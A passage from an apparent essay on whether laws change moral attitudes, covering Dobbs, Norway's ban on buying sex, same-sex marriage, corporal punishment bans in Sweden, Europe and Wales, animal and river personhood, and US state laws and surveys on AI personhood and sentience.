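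News coverage may explain why perceived support rose. Clark and colleagues found 21 polls about abortion from around that time, 20 of which showed strong support for abortion rights. News organisations covered only those 20, and about four million posts on Twitter engaged with polls showing majority support. People who might otherwise have inferred public opinion from the ruling therefore had much better evidence from polls. They may also have underestimated support to begin with. *Conservative Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Citizens* (Fornaro, 2025) reports a survey after the ruling in which Americans still underestimated support for abortion access, mostly because people who called themselves "pro-life" overestimated how many others agreed with them.

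The Court's reputation changed much more. An index of its perceived legitimacy fell by 11.3 points among Democrats between April and late June, and rose by nearly 8 among Republicans. About half of each change came after the leak but before any other major ruling that might have caused it.

Yet the Court influenced people on narrower questions. After the leak, support for overturning *Roe* rose by 3 points in the panel, almost entirely because more Republicans supported it. This fits poorly with Wheaton's model, in which people whose side has won should relax and move the other way.

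The ruling also seems to have changed when people thought a fetus becomes "viable, that is, a human life". The average answer in the panel fell by about a week, from just above 15 weeks of pregnancy to just below. The Mississippi law at issue in *Dobbs* banned abortion after 15 weeks, and Clark and colleagues think people anchored on that number. Because the survey wording combines a medical question with a moral one, some people may have come to see a fetus as a human life slightly earlier, but if so, this did not make them more opposed to abortion.

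### A reminder of *Dobbs*, and four years of living with it

In *Governing Reproduction* (2026), Giulia Fornaro describes an experiment she ran with 1,536 American adults in February 2023. Half of them read a passage about *Dobbs* before answering questions about abortion, and the others read it afterwards. The questions covered seven reasons for an abortion, including rape, danger to the woman's health and not wanting more children. Overall, the passage did not change people's own attitudes or their estimates of public opinion.

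By then almost everyone had heard of *Dobbs*, so the experiment tested the effect of a reminder, not of the ruling. The passage also mentioned critics who say that state legislatures don't fully represent voters. This could have weakened any impression that the new abortion laws had public support.

Among people who considered the Supreme Court representative, those who had read the passage were less supportive of abortion for reasons such as low income or not wanting more children. They also thought other Americans were less supportive. This fits the theory that a ruling persuades people who think the court speaks for them. But Fornaro asked whether the Court was representative after the passage, which said that conservative justices had written the decision. If the passage led some moderates to stop calling the Court representative, the people who still did so would be more conservative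 on average, and therefore less supportive of abortion, without anyone having changed their view of it.

Public opinion moved further from the Dobbs ruling over the next four years, the political scientists Laurel Elder, Mary-Kate Lizotte and Steven Greene write in Columbia Gorge News (2026). They report that more Americans now call themselves pro-choice and support legal abortion in all or most cases. A gap has also opened between women and men, with 56% of women and 41% of men holding that view. Greene says in an interview with Reid (*A Stunning Shift in Public Opinion Post-Dobbs*, 2026) that many people who once wanted a woman to have a good reason for an abortion now think it should be legal whatever the reason.

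Some of this shift may have happened without *Dobbs*. Support for legal abortion rose by six points in the decade before the ruling, according to Clark and colleagues. Elder and her colleagues describe opinion in the period before *Dobbs* as stable, but Gallup polls show some change. Between 1975 and 2021, the share who wanted abortion legal only in certain circumstances fell from 54% to 48%, and the share who wanted a complete ban fell from 22% to 19%. The remaining share, which includes those who wanted it legal in all circumstances, grew from 24% to 33%. Because the ruling applied to the whole country, researchers have no unaffected group of Americans for comparison.

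Another possible cause is the laws' practical effects. State bans led to widely reported cases of women who could not get treatment for miscarriages and other emergencies, and Elder and her colleagues think these cases led people to judge the laws by those effects. A survey three days after the ruling could not have detected this reaction, because the cases had not yet happened.

### Norway's ban on buying sex

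Norway made it a crime to buy sex in January 2009. Sweden had done so ten years earlier, and its law did not change when Norway's did. In *Do Laws Affect Attitudes?*, Andreas Kotsadam and Niklas Jakobsson (2011) surveyed the same people in both countries before and after the Norwegian ban, and compared the change in attitudes in Norway with the change in Sweden (a difference-in-differences design).

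Norway's ban on buying sex had no effect on moral attitudes to prostitution in the country as a whole. In Oslo, where prostitution had been more visible, people became more negative about buying sex. A ban may influence people more if they have seen the conduct it forbids and can notice when it becomes less common. People who had never encountered prostitution had less reason to keep thinking about the law.

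Sweden is a useful but imperfect comparison. If its own law was still gradually making Swedes disapprove of buying sex, subtracting the Swedish change as if it were all a background trend would understate the effect of the Norwegian law. Studies of places that pass similar laws at different times often have this problem, which may help explain why researchers disagree about the effect of same-sex marriage laws on attitudes.

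### Why studies of same-sex marriage disagree

Wheaton found that legalising same-sex marriage made Americans feel less warmly towards gay people. Flores and Barclay found that hostility fell most in states that had just legalised it, and Aksoy and colleagues found that attitudes improved modestly in Europe. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A European could agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish without feeling any warmth towards them. The European study also mostly covered civil partnerships, which may threaten fewer people's idea of marriage.

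But the choice of comparison states probably matters more. Wheaton's data on legalisation run from 2012 to 2016, and same-sex marriage was legal in every state after June 2015, so the last survey included no states without it. Wheaton could only compare how attitudes changed in states that had recently legalised it with how they changed in states where the law stayed the same during those years, most of which had legalised it earlier.

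This kind of comparison can make a helpful law look harmful. Suppose legalisation makes people one point warmer towards gay people for every year it is in force, perhaps because they meet more married gay couples, and that nothing else affects their attitudes.

| State | Years with the law between the 2012 and 2016 surveys | Change in warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Legalised in 2008 | 4 | +4 points |
| Legalised in 2015 | 1 | +1 point |
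| Apparent effect of legalisation | | −3 points |

The law improved attitudes in both states, but the standard calculation gives a 3-point backlash because it treats all of the first state's improvement as a background trend. If a law's effect fades, as it may have in Europe, the calculation instead overstates how much the law improved attitudes.

Wheaton checked his results for the Equal Rights Amendments with an estimator designed to avoid this problem. The estimated fall in men's support for equality was 19 points instead of 15, though less certain, so the timing of the laws doesn't seem to explain that backlash. He did not report the same check for same-sex marriage, where it is needed more. He also found signs that attitudes in the legalising states were already changing differently before the law, in the opposite direction from a backlash.

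The samples and dates differ too. Project Implicit's volunteers showed less bias after their own states legalised same-sex marriage, but those in the 15 states that had not done so showed more bias after *Obergefell*. If both changes were real, a comparison of late states with early ones between 2012 and 2016 would show a large negative effect. Wheaton's result may therefore describe the states that legalised last rather than the general effect of legalisation.

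In Iowa and in Tankard and Paluck's panel, researchers re-interviewed people within days or weeks of a ruling. That was too soon to detect a backlash that developed over several years, as parents argued with their children about the law or politicians campaigned against it. Wheaton's surveys were years apart, so they could detect such a backlash, but they also picked up the effects of other events in those years.

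### What might make backlash more likely?

Whether people think a law reflects majority opinion seems to matter most for perceived norms. After *Obergefell*, which most Americans supported, people thought public support for same-sex marriage had grown. After *Dobbs*, which most opposed, they thought more people supported legal abortion. But majority support doesn't seem to prevent a backlash in personal attitudes. Voters had approved all the state Equal Rights Amendments, and men still became less supportive of them. A clear majority might still reduce the backlash. Wheaton found one even when he studied only the closest votes, but that doesn't show whether it was smaller in states where the amendment won easily.

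The type of institution that makes the law may matter less than people expect. Bishin and colleagues found no backlash whether a court or a legislature granted gay rights. Gunderson, Askew and colleagues (2025) found that state court rulings in favour of abortion rights were consistently popular while rulings against them were increasingly unpopular, so reactions to the same kind of court depended on what it decided. Trust in the particular lawmakers could still matter, as Deal suggested when he pointed out that a conservative justice wrote the *Bostock* decision. Researchers could test this by describing the same ruling to all participants and varying only which party's judges supported it. They would need to measure trust in the court beforehand to avoid the problem in Fornaro's experiment.

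Visible opposition could weaken a law's message, as the polls apparently did after *Dobbs*. It's less clear that opposition changes people's own attitudes. Wheaton found that newspapers printed more articles about the subject after a state passed an Equal Rights Amendment, but he found no increase in the negative share. His method was crude, since it classified articles as positive or negative by whether they contained words such as "good" or "bad". An experiment could show people the same new law with or without news of protests, then ask separately what they think and what they believe others think.

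The best candidate explanation for backlash is that a law threatens values people want to pass on or a status they want to keep. This would explain why men reacted to the Equal Rights Amendments but women did not, why fathers reacted most, and why taxes and the minimum wage had no such effect. It might also explain why white attitudes got worse after the Voting Rights Act only where there were enough black residents to gain real political power.

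Researchers haven't tested a further prediction of Wheaton's explanation. If parents exaggerate their views to influence their children, they should express more opposition to a law to their children than in an anonymous survey. If they are equally opposed in the survey, the law has probably changed what they believe, and resentment over status would explain the backlash better than a parenting strategy would.

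## Did laws protecting children and animals increase concern for them?

Women, gay people and black Americans helped win the laws that protect them by voting, suing and marching. Small children and animals can't do any of this, so legislatures protect them only if other people care about them. The laws then do little unless people go on caring, because a small child is unlikely to report a parent and an animal can't report anyone. So for children and animals, it matters a great deal whether a law increases moral concern or only changes what people do.

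Children have an advantage over animals because every adult was once a child and can speak for them from experience. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Children's Rights*, which looks for lessons for animal advocates, points out that many campaigners against hitting children could describe from memory what being hit felt like.

Most of the evidence concerns bans on hitting children. By 2024, 65 countries had banned it in homes as well as schools, according to *Legislating to Prevent Violence against Children*, a study by the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Researchers measure both whether parents approve of physical punishment and whether they use it, and the two can differ widely. In Argentina, only 3% of parents said that a child needs physical punishment, but more than a third used it.

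### Sweden's reforms, 1928 to 1979

In 1979 Sweden became the first country to ban parents from hitting their children, after half a century of smaller reforms. It had ended beatings in secondary schools in 1928. In 1957 Parliament removed the section of the Penal Code that let parents use force to discipline a child, and in 1966 it removed a similar right from the Parents' Code, which covers family law. After that no statute allowed parents to hit their children, but none clearly forbade it. In 1975 a father beat his three-year-old daughter so badly that she went to hospital with bruises all over her body, and a court acquitted him because he had not exceeded his right to chastise her. A government commission then recommended an explicit ban, which Parliament passed by 259 votes to 6.

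Sweden's ban on corporal punishment was close to a purely expressive law. It was meant to change attitudes and carried no penalties of its own, since the Penal Code already covered assault. The government sent a 16-page pamphlet to every household with a young child and printed information about the law on milk cartons for two months. By 1981, 99% of Swedes had heard of it. But the pamphlet also suggested other ways to discipline children, so parents who changed their minds may have been responding to that advice rather than to the law.

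### Did Swedish opinion change first?

*Findings of International Research on Law Reform*, by the Canadian researcher Joan Durrant, traces the fall in Swedish approval of physical punishment from 1965 to 2011. The table also includes figures for 1968 and 1971, from the same series of polls as the 1965 and 1981 figures.

| Year | Swedes who approved of physical punishment | Average fall per year since the previous row |
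|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 53% | |
| 1968 | 42% | 3.7 points |
| 1971 | 35% | 2.3 points |
| 1981 | 26% | 0.9 points |
| 1995 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 1999 | 10% | 0.3 points |
| 2011 | 8% | 0.2 points |

Durrant wrote that Sweden's 1979 smacking ban and the education campaigns appear to have been "extremely effective in altering the social climate". *Sweden's smacking ban*, a critique by the Christian Institute, a British group that opposes such bans, quotes and disputes this conclusion. Roberts (2000), in *Changing public attitudes towards corporal punishment*, also rejected it after a time-series analysis of the polls. He found that support for corporal punishment began to fall years before the ban and that the ban did not speed up the fall. He concluded that the law did not change opinion and may instead have resulted from it.

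The table supports him on the timing. Most of the fall came before 1979, and the fastest part came in the 1960s. But his test would be hard for any law to pass, because support could not have kept falling at its early pace. At three points a year from 1971, it would have reached zero by 1983. The ban looks more effective if we measure the fall in proportions instead of points. The group who approved shrank by about 3% a year between 1971 and 1981, and by about 6% a year between 1981 and 1995. The later figures also come from different organisations, and the early polls asked whether physical punishment was sometimes necessary. People might answer that differently from a question about whether they support it. The polls therefore show that much of the change came before the ban, but they don't show that the ban had no effect.

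Defenders of the law can reply that the relevant date is 1966, not 1979. The steep fall between 1965 and 1971 coincided with the 1966 reform, which Parliament passed when about half the population still thought hitting children was sometimes necessary, so the reform can't simply have reflected majority opinion. But in 1971, 60% of Swedes did not know that the law had stopped allowing parents to hit their children. Public debate about the reform might still have reached them, or they might have heard the same arguments from teachers and nurses.

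One early episode suggests that experience also changed minds. In 1959, as an experiment, officials asked teachers in Sweden's welfare schools to stop hitting pupils for a year. By the end, the headmasters no longer thought beating was necessary, apparently because they had found they could manage without it.

Swedish parents' behaviour changed more slowly than their opinions. About one adult in ten approved of physical punishment in the mid-1990s, but half of Swedish children in 1994 said they had received it. Police reports of suspected assaults on children rose by 190% between 1990 and 1999, although interviews with parents in 1980, 2000 and 2006 showed a sharp fall in the more serious forms of punishment. The Swedish government describes both trends in a passage quoted in *The experience of countries that have outlawed all physical punishment*, a page by Children Are Unbeatable!, which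 campaigns for bans. If violence was falling, people had probably become more willing to report it. Reports from neighbours would suggest some concern for the children, but schools and doctors may simply have begun to report more cases as a matter of routine.

### Five countries in 2007

Bussmann, Erthal and Schroth (2009), in *The Effect of Banning Corporal Punishment in Europe*, compared Sweden with four other countries. They chose the countries for their different combinations of laws and publicity campaigns, and interviewed 1,000 parents in each, mostly in late 2007.

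| Country | Ban at the time | Campaigns | Had given a child a mild slap on the face | Could not raise a child without some physical punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | since 1979 | intensive and continuous | 14% | 18% |
| Austria | since 1989 | none nationwide | 50% | 15–20% |
| Germany | since 2000 | brief | 43% | 15–20% |
| Spain | none | since 1998 | 55% | 15–20% |
| France | none | none nationwide | 72% | 43% |

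On this measure of approval, Spanish parents resembled parents in the countries with bans. But nearly half of Spanish parents had used severe punishment, such as beating a child with an object, more than once. The share was about the same in France, but it was 14% in Austria and Germany and 3% in Sweden. Bans were therefore more closely associated with what parents did than with what they approved of. Spain's campaigns may have changed parents' views without changing what they did at home.

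Attitudes differed more when the questions were more specific. For example, 31% of Spanish parents and 6% of Swedish parents agreed that slapping a child was better than ignoring the child and no longer talking to them.

Bussmann and colleagues concluded that there can "no longer be any doubt" that bans reduce violence, but their own figures leave some doubt. They also asked parents how they had been punished as children, which gives a rough picture of each country a generation earlier. The table covers parents born before 1962, who were at least 17 when Sweden passed its ban, and uses "violent" to mean repeated severe punishment.

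| Country | Had a violent upbringing | Gave their own children one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 24% | 4% | −20 points |
| Austria | 51% | 15% | −37 points |
| Germany | 56% | 19% | −37 points |
| Spain | 72% | 54% | −18 points |
| France | 72% | 46% | −26 points |

Simply comparing the countries in 2007 exaggerates the effect of banning corporal punishment, because Sweden was already far less violent toward children than the others before its ban, and Spain and France were already the most violent. Violence still fell about 15 points more in Austria and Germany than in Spain and France, which looks like an effect of the law. But Germany's ban was only seven years old, and some of the children had spent most of their childhood before it took effect. If the ban were the main cause, violence should have fallen less in Germany than in Austria, which introduced its ban 11 years earlier.

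Only about a third of Austrian and German parents knew the law on hitting children, compared with almost 90% of Swedes. Parents who thought hitting was illegal also hit less and approved of it less, which Bussmann and colleagues interpret as the law's influence. But the parents' views could as easily have shaped their beliefs about the law, since people tend to assume that the law forbids what they already think is wrong.

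A later comparison of six countries, *Parental Use of Corporal Punishment in Europe*, found that the odds of frequent physical punishment were 1.7 times higher where it was legal. But the share of parents who used it often was 9% in Romania and 3% in Germany, which both have bans, and 12% in Turkey, which had none. Romania's rate was closer to Turkey's than to Germany's.

### Changes after bans in poorer countries

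Surveys in poorer countries allow better comparisons, because researchers asked about punishment both before and after some of the bans. CGD used surveys from 24 low- and middle-income countries, nine of which introduced a ban. Before the bans, support for physical punishment was already 22 points lower in those nine than in the other countries, so reverse causation is a serious problem here too. After the bans, support for physical punishment or its use fell significantly in four countries, rose in four and stayed the same in one. In Nepal, fewer parents supported it after the ban but more used it, while the opposite happened in Laos.

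*Corporal Punishment Bans and Change over Time in Corporal Punishment* (Pace, 2024) compared nine countries with bans to 13 similar countries without them. It used a difference-in-differences method that accounts for laws passed in different years, which some of the studies of same-sex marriage did not. After a ban, the share of households that used moderate punishment such as spanking rose by 5.5 percentage points relative to the comparison countries, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 1-point fall to a 12-point rise. Beating fell by half a point, which could also be chance. These estimates cover only what households did, and there seems to be no equally careful study of approval across many countries.

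The closest evidence comes from Kenya, which banned physical punishment in 2010. From 2008 to 2016, *Change in Caregivers' Attitudes and Use of Corporal Punishment* followed 1,086 mothers in Kenya and six countries without bans. It measured both whether they thought physical punishment worked (a personal attitude) and whether they thought it was normal (a perceived norm). CGD reports that both use and approval fell in Kenya after the ban. Parents tend to hit teenagers less than small children, so the comparison countries help distinguish the ban's effect from the effect of the children growing older. But the ban was part of a new constitution that changed much else in Kenya, and one country is a small basis for a general conclusion.

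### Wales before and after its ban

Wales offers the most detailed record of opinion around a recent ban. In 2020 its parliament passed a law removing "reasonable punishment" as a defence for parents charged with assault, and the law came into force on 21 March 2022. *Public attitudes to physical punishment* (Timmins, 2025) reports eight surveys of about 1,000 adults each. The table omits the first two, from 2018 and 2019, because they were face to face and the later ones were online.

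| Share of adults who | Nov 2020 | Nov 2021 | Mar 2022 | Nov 2022 | Nov 2023 | Nov 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| think the law forbids smacking | 68% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| favour the change in the law | 38% | 48% | 59% | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| oppose the change | 25% | 24% | 20% | 22% | 23% | 26% |
| think smacking is sometimes necessary | 34% | 30% | 23% | 27% | 29% | 29% |

Support for the law rose by 17 points in four years, but the share of opponents was about the same at the end as at the beginning. Most of the new supporters had been undecided or had wanted more information. This fits Nadler's suggestion that law has the most influence where people have no firm opinion.

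The share of people who believed smacking is sometimes necessary, by contrast, fell to 23% in March 2022 and then rose to 29%, almost the same as in November 2021. The low point came just before the law took effect, at the end of the heaviest advertising. This timing suggests that the campaign caused the fall. It also counts against rationalisation, which should have lowered the figure once the ban was in force. Attitudes to gay people in Europe may have shown a similar improvement that faded as the law dropped out of the news.

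A Welsh Government review (2025) also links awareness of the law to the campaign. When the government announced the review, it described "a shift in attitudes", which is a fair description of support for the law but hardly of opinions about smacking.

Parents' use of physical punishment had been declining for years. Welsh Government research found that the share of UK parents who reported using any fell from 44% in 2012 to 24% in 2022, with no differences between the UK's countries. In 2022, England had no ban on physical punishment, and the Welsh ban had only just begun.

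### Concern for children or disapproval of hitting?

Parents can come to think hitting is wrong without caring more about their children, just as a landlord can learn that lead paint harms children without caring more about them. Bussmann and colleagues counted parents as nonviolent even if they punished a child by refusing to speak to them. They also found that most parents in every country they studied rejected violence, but many did not consider a slap violent. If a law led these parents to see slapping as violence, they could turn against it without becoming more concerned for their children.

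The Welsh survey offers slight evidence about concern for children, because supporters of the law had to explain their view in their own words. In 2020, 5% of them said that smacking harms children and 6% said that the law would protect children. By 2024 these figures had risen to 11% and 10%, though supporters may have been repeating the advertisements. The most common answer in 2024, from 41% of supporters, was that they disagreed with hitting children.

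Greater concern should also affect behavior that a law doesn't cover. For instance, a law against domestic violence might make people gentler with their children if it made them care more about anyone vulnerable at home. Wu and Pesando (2025), in *No Evidence That Anti-Domestic Violence Laws Reduce Violent Child Discipline*, found no such effect in sub-Saharan Africa.

The bans therefore probably did not create much concern where there was none. Sweden's 1979 ban mostly followed a change in attitudes that was already well under way. Sweden's 1966 reform and the Welsh law are better examples of a committed minority changing the law ahead of public opinion, since neither had clear majority support when it passed. In Wales, heavy advertising then helped spread the minority's view of the law, but its view of smacking spread much less.

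### Animals and rivers

There is very little evidence about animals. It is hard to find a study that measured attitudes before and after a country banned a farming practice, declared animals sentient or made an animal a legal person. It is also hard to find an experiment in which researchers told only some participants that an animal or a river had legal standing, then asked all of them how much its interests mattered. Kara-Yakoubian's deer-hunting story comes closest, but it measured opinions of the hunting, not concern for the deer.

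Animal Charity Evaluators infers from the history of children's rights that laws against violence reduce it by communicating a new norm. Even if this is true for children, it is a claim about behaviour, and most people never confine or slaughter farm animals themselves. They affect these animals mainly through what they buy and how they vote.

Some animal laws clearly reflected concern that already existed. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. The law came directly from voters' views, so the vote doesn't show whether the law changed anyone's mind. The ban also makes later concern harder to measure, because a shopper who buys cage-free eggs in California may care about hens or may have found no other eggs for sale.

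Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 would make a better test. It recognises vertebrates, crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient, and it places duties on ministers but not on ordinary people. Researchers could have asked British people before and after the Act how much a lobster's suffering matters, and compared any change with the change in a country without such a law. They would also have had to account for the scientific review that persuaded the government to include lobsters, because the review itself might have changed people's views. An experiment could isolate the Act's effect by telling all participants about the review but only half of them about the Act.

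In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, as part of a settlement with Māori who had long regarded it as an ancestor and had pursued their claims to it for generations. The law therefore reflected concern they already had. Other New Zealanders may since have come to share that concern, but this would be hard to establish from a survey. Increased support for protecting the river could reflect respect for the Māori claim or a wish for clean water, rather than concern for the river's own sake.

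## What do law and public opinion now say about the status of AI systems?

AI systems don't have legal personhood under current American law. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights or duties, and companies have it too. American legislators first denied it to AI systems during an argument about rivers and animals. Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to prevent AI systems from gaining personhood or to declare that they are not conscious. Four states have enacted such a bill, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

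| State | Status of the law or bill | Effect on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | They "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | The legal term "person" excludes them |
| Utah | Law since May 2024 | No court, legislature or agency may grant or recognise their personhood |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | The legal term "person" excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines |
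| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026, not enacted | They could not have personhood |
| Ohio | In a House committee in April 2026 | They would be "nonsentient entities" and could not be persons |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 | They could not be persons or shield anyone from criminal liability |

### What the four laws do

All four laws are about personhood, and none declares that AI systems lack consciousness or feelings. Idaho enacted the first on 31 March 2022, a month after its introduction, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. It denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" (Idaho Code, *Personhood Status*, 2023) and does not change the status of existing companies and towns.

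Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bans legal personhood for 11 categories, including AI, weather, plants and "an astronomical object". It defines personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other legal person, so an AI system in Utah can't have even the limited status of a company.

A state can deny personhood to a being and still protect it. Utah denies personhood to animals as well as AI systems, but cruelty to animals is a crime there. Utah could presumably outlaw mistreatment of AI systems too.

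Legislators in two states removed broader statements about the standing of AI from bills before passing them. An early draft from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly said that an individual's rights are "superior and not equal" to those of AI, animals, corporations and governments. The enacted version, *House Bill No. 1361*, only changes the definition of "person". Tennessee's bill originally excluded AI from the terms "life" and "natural person" as well as "person", according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The enacted version, as FastDemocracy summarises it, covers only "person".

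These laws have had little practical effect so far, because AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers expects their main effect to be stopping judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases. For now, they are mainly statements of principle, like Sweden's ban on hitting children, and can influence only residents who have heard of them.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. It overstates the problem when it says they settle the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal its own statutes and a court might strike one down. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, sued Utah in January 2025, arguing that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken a decision away from the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026.

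### Why legislators proposed them

The early laws were mainly about nature. The sponsor of Idaho's law, Tammy Nichols, wanted to prevent people from using personhood to increase environmental protection, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. KSL's *What is a person?* reports that the sponsor of Utah's law complained that "attorneys and environmentalists" were using personhood as a weapon.

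Washington's bill had a similar origin. In November 2024, voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, a state representative introduced a bill to ban legal status for nonhuman entities, including AI and atmospheric gases. The Regulatory Review found that this bill and others in South Carolina and Missouri used Utah's list and definitions. It concluded that in most of these states, legislators never debated AI consciousness as a separate issue.

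In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) calls the Idaho and Utah laws a "legislative backlash" against efforts to extend personhood. He means a reaction by lawmakers, whereas Wheaton studied backlash in public attitudes. The early laws are also weak evidence of what voters thought of AI.

Newer bills address AI more directly. Sponsors of Tennessee's bill mentioned robots appointed as chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and deaths linked to AI companions, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", as reported in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*.

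Many sponsors also want to stop companies from blaming their software for harm. Thaddeus Claggett, the Ohio sponsor, says in Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) that courts must be able to hold a human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Kentucky's proposal has the same aim. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, wants to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to escape criminal liability.

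Claggett's bill, published by the Ohio Legislature, goes further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and forbidding anyone to consider them conscious or self-aware. A Missouri bill contains a similar declaration.

Ohio's legislature could make owners and developers liable for AI harms without taking any position on sentience. The law already holds people responsible in both kinds of case, since a dog's owner may have to pay if it bites someone, even though the dog can feel pain, and a court can fine a company, which feels nothing. Claggett's reason for the declaration is religious. He believes that only humans are made in the image of God, and that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient".

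The Ohio House of Representatives listed the Ohio bill as still in committee in April 2026. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before its December deadline. Oklahoma's bill passed the House 94 to 2 and a Senate committee approved it in April, according to PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546*, but Oklahoma was not among the four states with a law in September.

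A legislature could also recognise AI systems as persons for reasons unrelated to the systems' interests. A 2017 draft report in the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots could have "electronic personalities", mainly to settle who pays when an autonomous robot causes damage. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes how this proposal prompted much of the later debate. Also in 2017, Saudi Arabia gave honorary citizenship to a robot called Sophia. Neither the proposal nor the grant of citizenship was a finding about robots' feelings.

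Some AI companies take the possibility of AI interests seriously. Anthropic, for instance, has called its model's moral status "deeply uncertain". But a company's statement has no legal force, and people may suspect a commercial motive.

### Do people think AI systems have experiences?

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, or would have it by a given date. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and has feelings such as pleasure or pain.

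| Median estimate of the chance that AI systems | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| will have it by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will have it by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never have it | 10% | 25% |

Claggett's certainty is therefore unusual among both researchers and the public, but the forecasts are rough. When Dreksler and colleagues instead asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the median answer in both groups was 2050. Respondents could not answer "never" to this version, which may have made their forecasts earlier.

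The medians also don't show that a minority already took the possibility seriously. The public's mean estimate for 2024 was 16%, about three times the median, because some people gave much higher figures than most. This helps reconcile the survey with the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, which found in 2023 that one in five adults in the United States believed some AI systems were already sentient.

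Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had experiences before giving it any moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%, higher than its median forecast even for 2100. Taken at face value, these medians suggest that the typical respondent did not expect to owe AI systems any moral consideration this century. However, the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other, and few people have practice in setting such a threshold.

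These opinions could change quickly. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book, while most researchers did not. Someone who shares the public's view and then gets good advice from an AI therapist has to conclude either that the system has experiences or that therapy doesn't require them. AI systems have become much more capable since May 2024, so more people will have faced that choice.

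### Should the law protect a sentient AI?

In an earlier survey, reported in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults to assume that an AI system could feel pleasure and pain. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects each of nine groups and how much it should. They also answered whether each group included at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and whether the group should be able to sue in some cases. The table shows the results for five of the groups.

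| Group | Protection now | Protection it should have | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

Respondents wanted twice as much protection for sentient AI as they thought it had, but less than they wanted for any other group except corporations. Most of them evidently didn't think the ability to suffer was sufficient for strong protection, or necessary, since they gave a score of 85 to the environment, which includes things that can't feel, such as rivers.

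Legal status does not necessarily reflect concern, as the figures for corporations show. Corporations have long been legal persons, and two-thirds of respondents thought they should be able to sue. Yet respondents wanted less protection for corporations than for any other group, perhaps because they thought corporations already had far too much.

Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did, and were more likely to count some AI systems as persons. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether AI should be able to sue.

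Only a third of respondents accepted personhood for sentient AI, so the laws in Idaho and elsewhere probably match majority opinion. But the votes in some legislatures were far more lopsided than public opinion. Tennessee's House passed its bill 93 to 2, and Oklahoma's margin was similar. If residents treat such a vote as a guide to public opinion, as McAdams's attitudinal theory predicts, they will underestimate how many people would accept personhood for AI if it could suffer.

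Support for legal rights was similar in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, where 38% of adults favoured them for sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues asked people to imagine an AI system that they were confident had experiences, and found that support varied with the kind of right. More people agreed than disagreed that the system deserved respect, legal protection and the sort of care people give to pets. Political rights such as voting were among the least popular. Among the public, 49% favoured giving it access to energy, maintenance and other computing resources, as did 35% of researchers.

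A strong majority in both groups also thought that such a system should be held accountable for its actions. The liability bills would do nearly the opposite, since their sponsors want the law to hold only humans responsible. The two views are compatible if people think today's systems have no experiences, but they would conflict if that belief changed.

Dreksler and colleagues came close to measuring moral concern when they asked whether society should protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for their own sake. Opinion was largely divided in both groups. Support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to that for protecting businesses.

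Some people would rather avoid the problem by not creating such systems. In the 2023 survey, 69% of adults supported a ban on sentient AI. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey a year later, 31% of the public agreed with a government ban on AI systems with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a year, so the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap.

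### Telling people that a river has rights

Lima and colleagues tested whether information about the law can change opinions about AI rights. They recruited 1,270 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them to rate 11 possible rights for AI systems or robots on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). On average, participants opposed every right except protection from cruel treatment.

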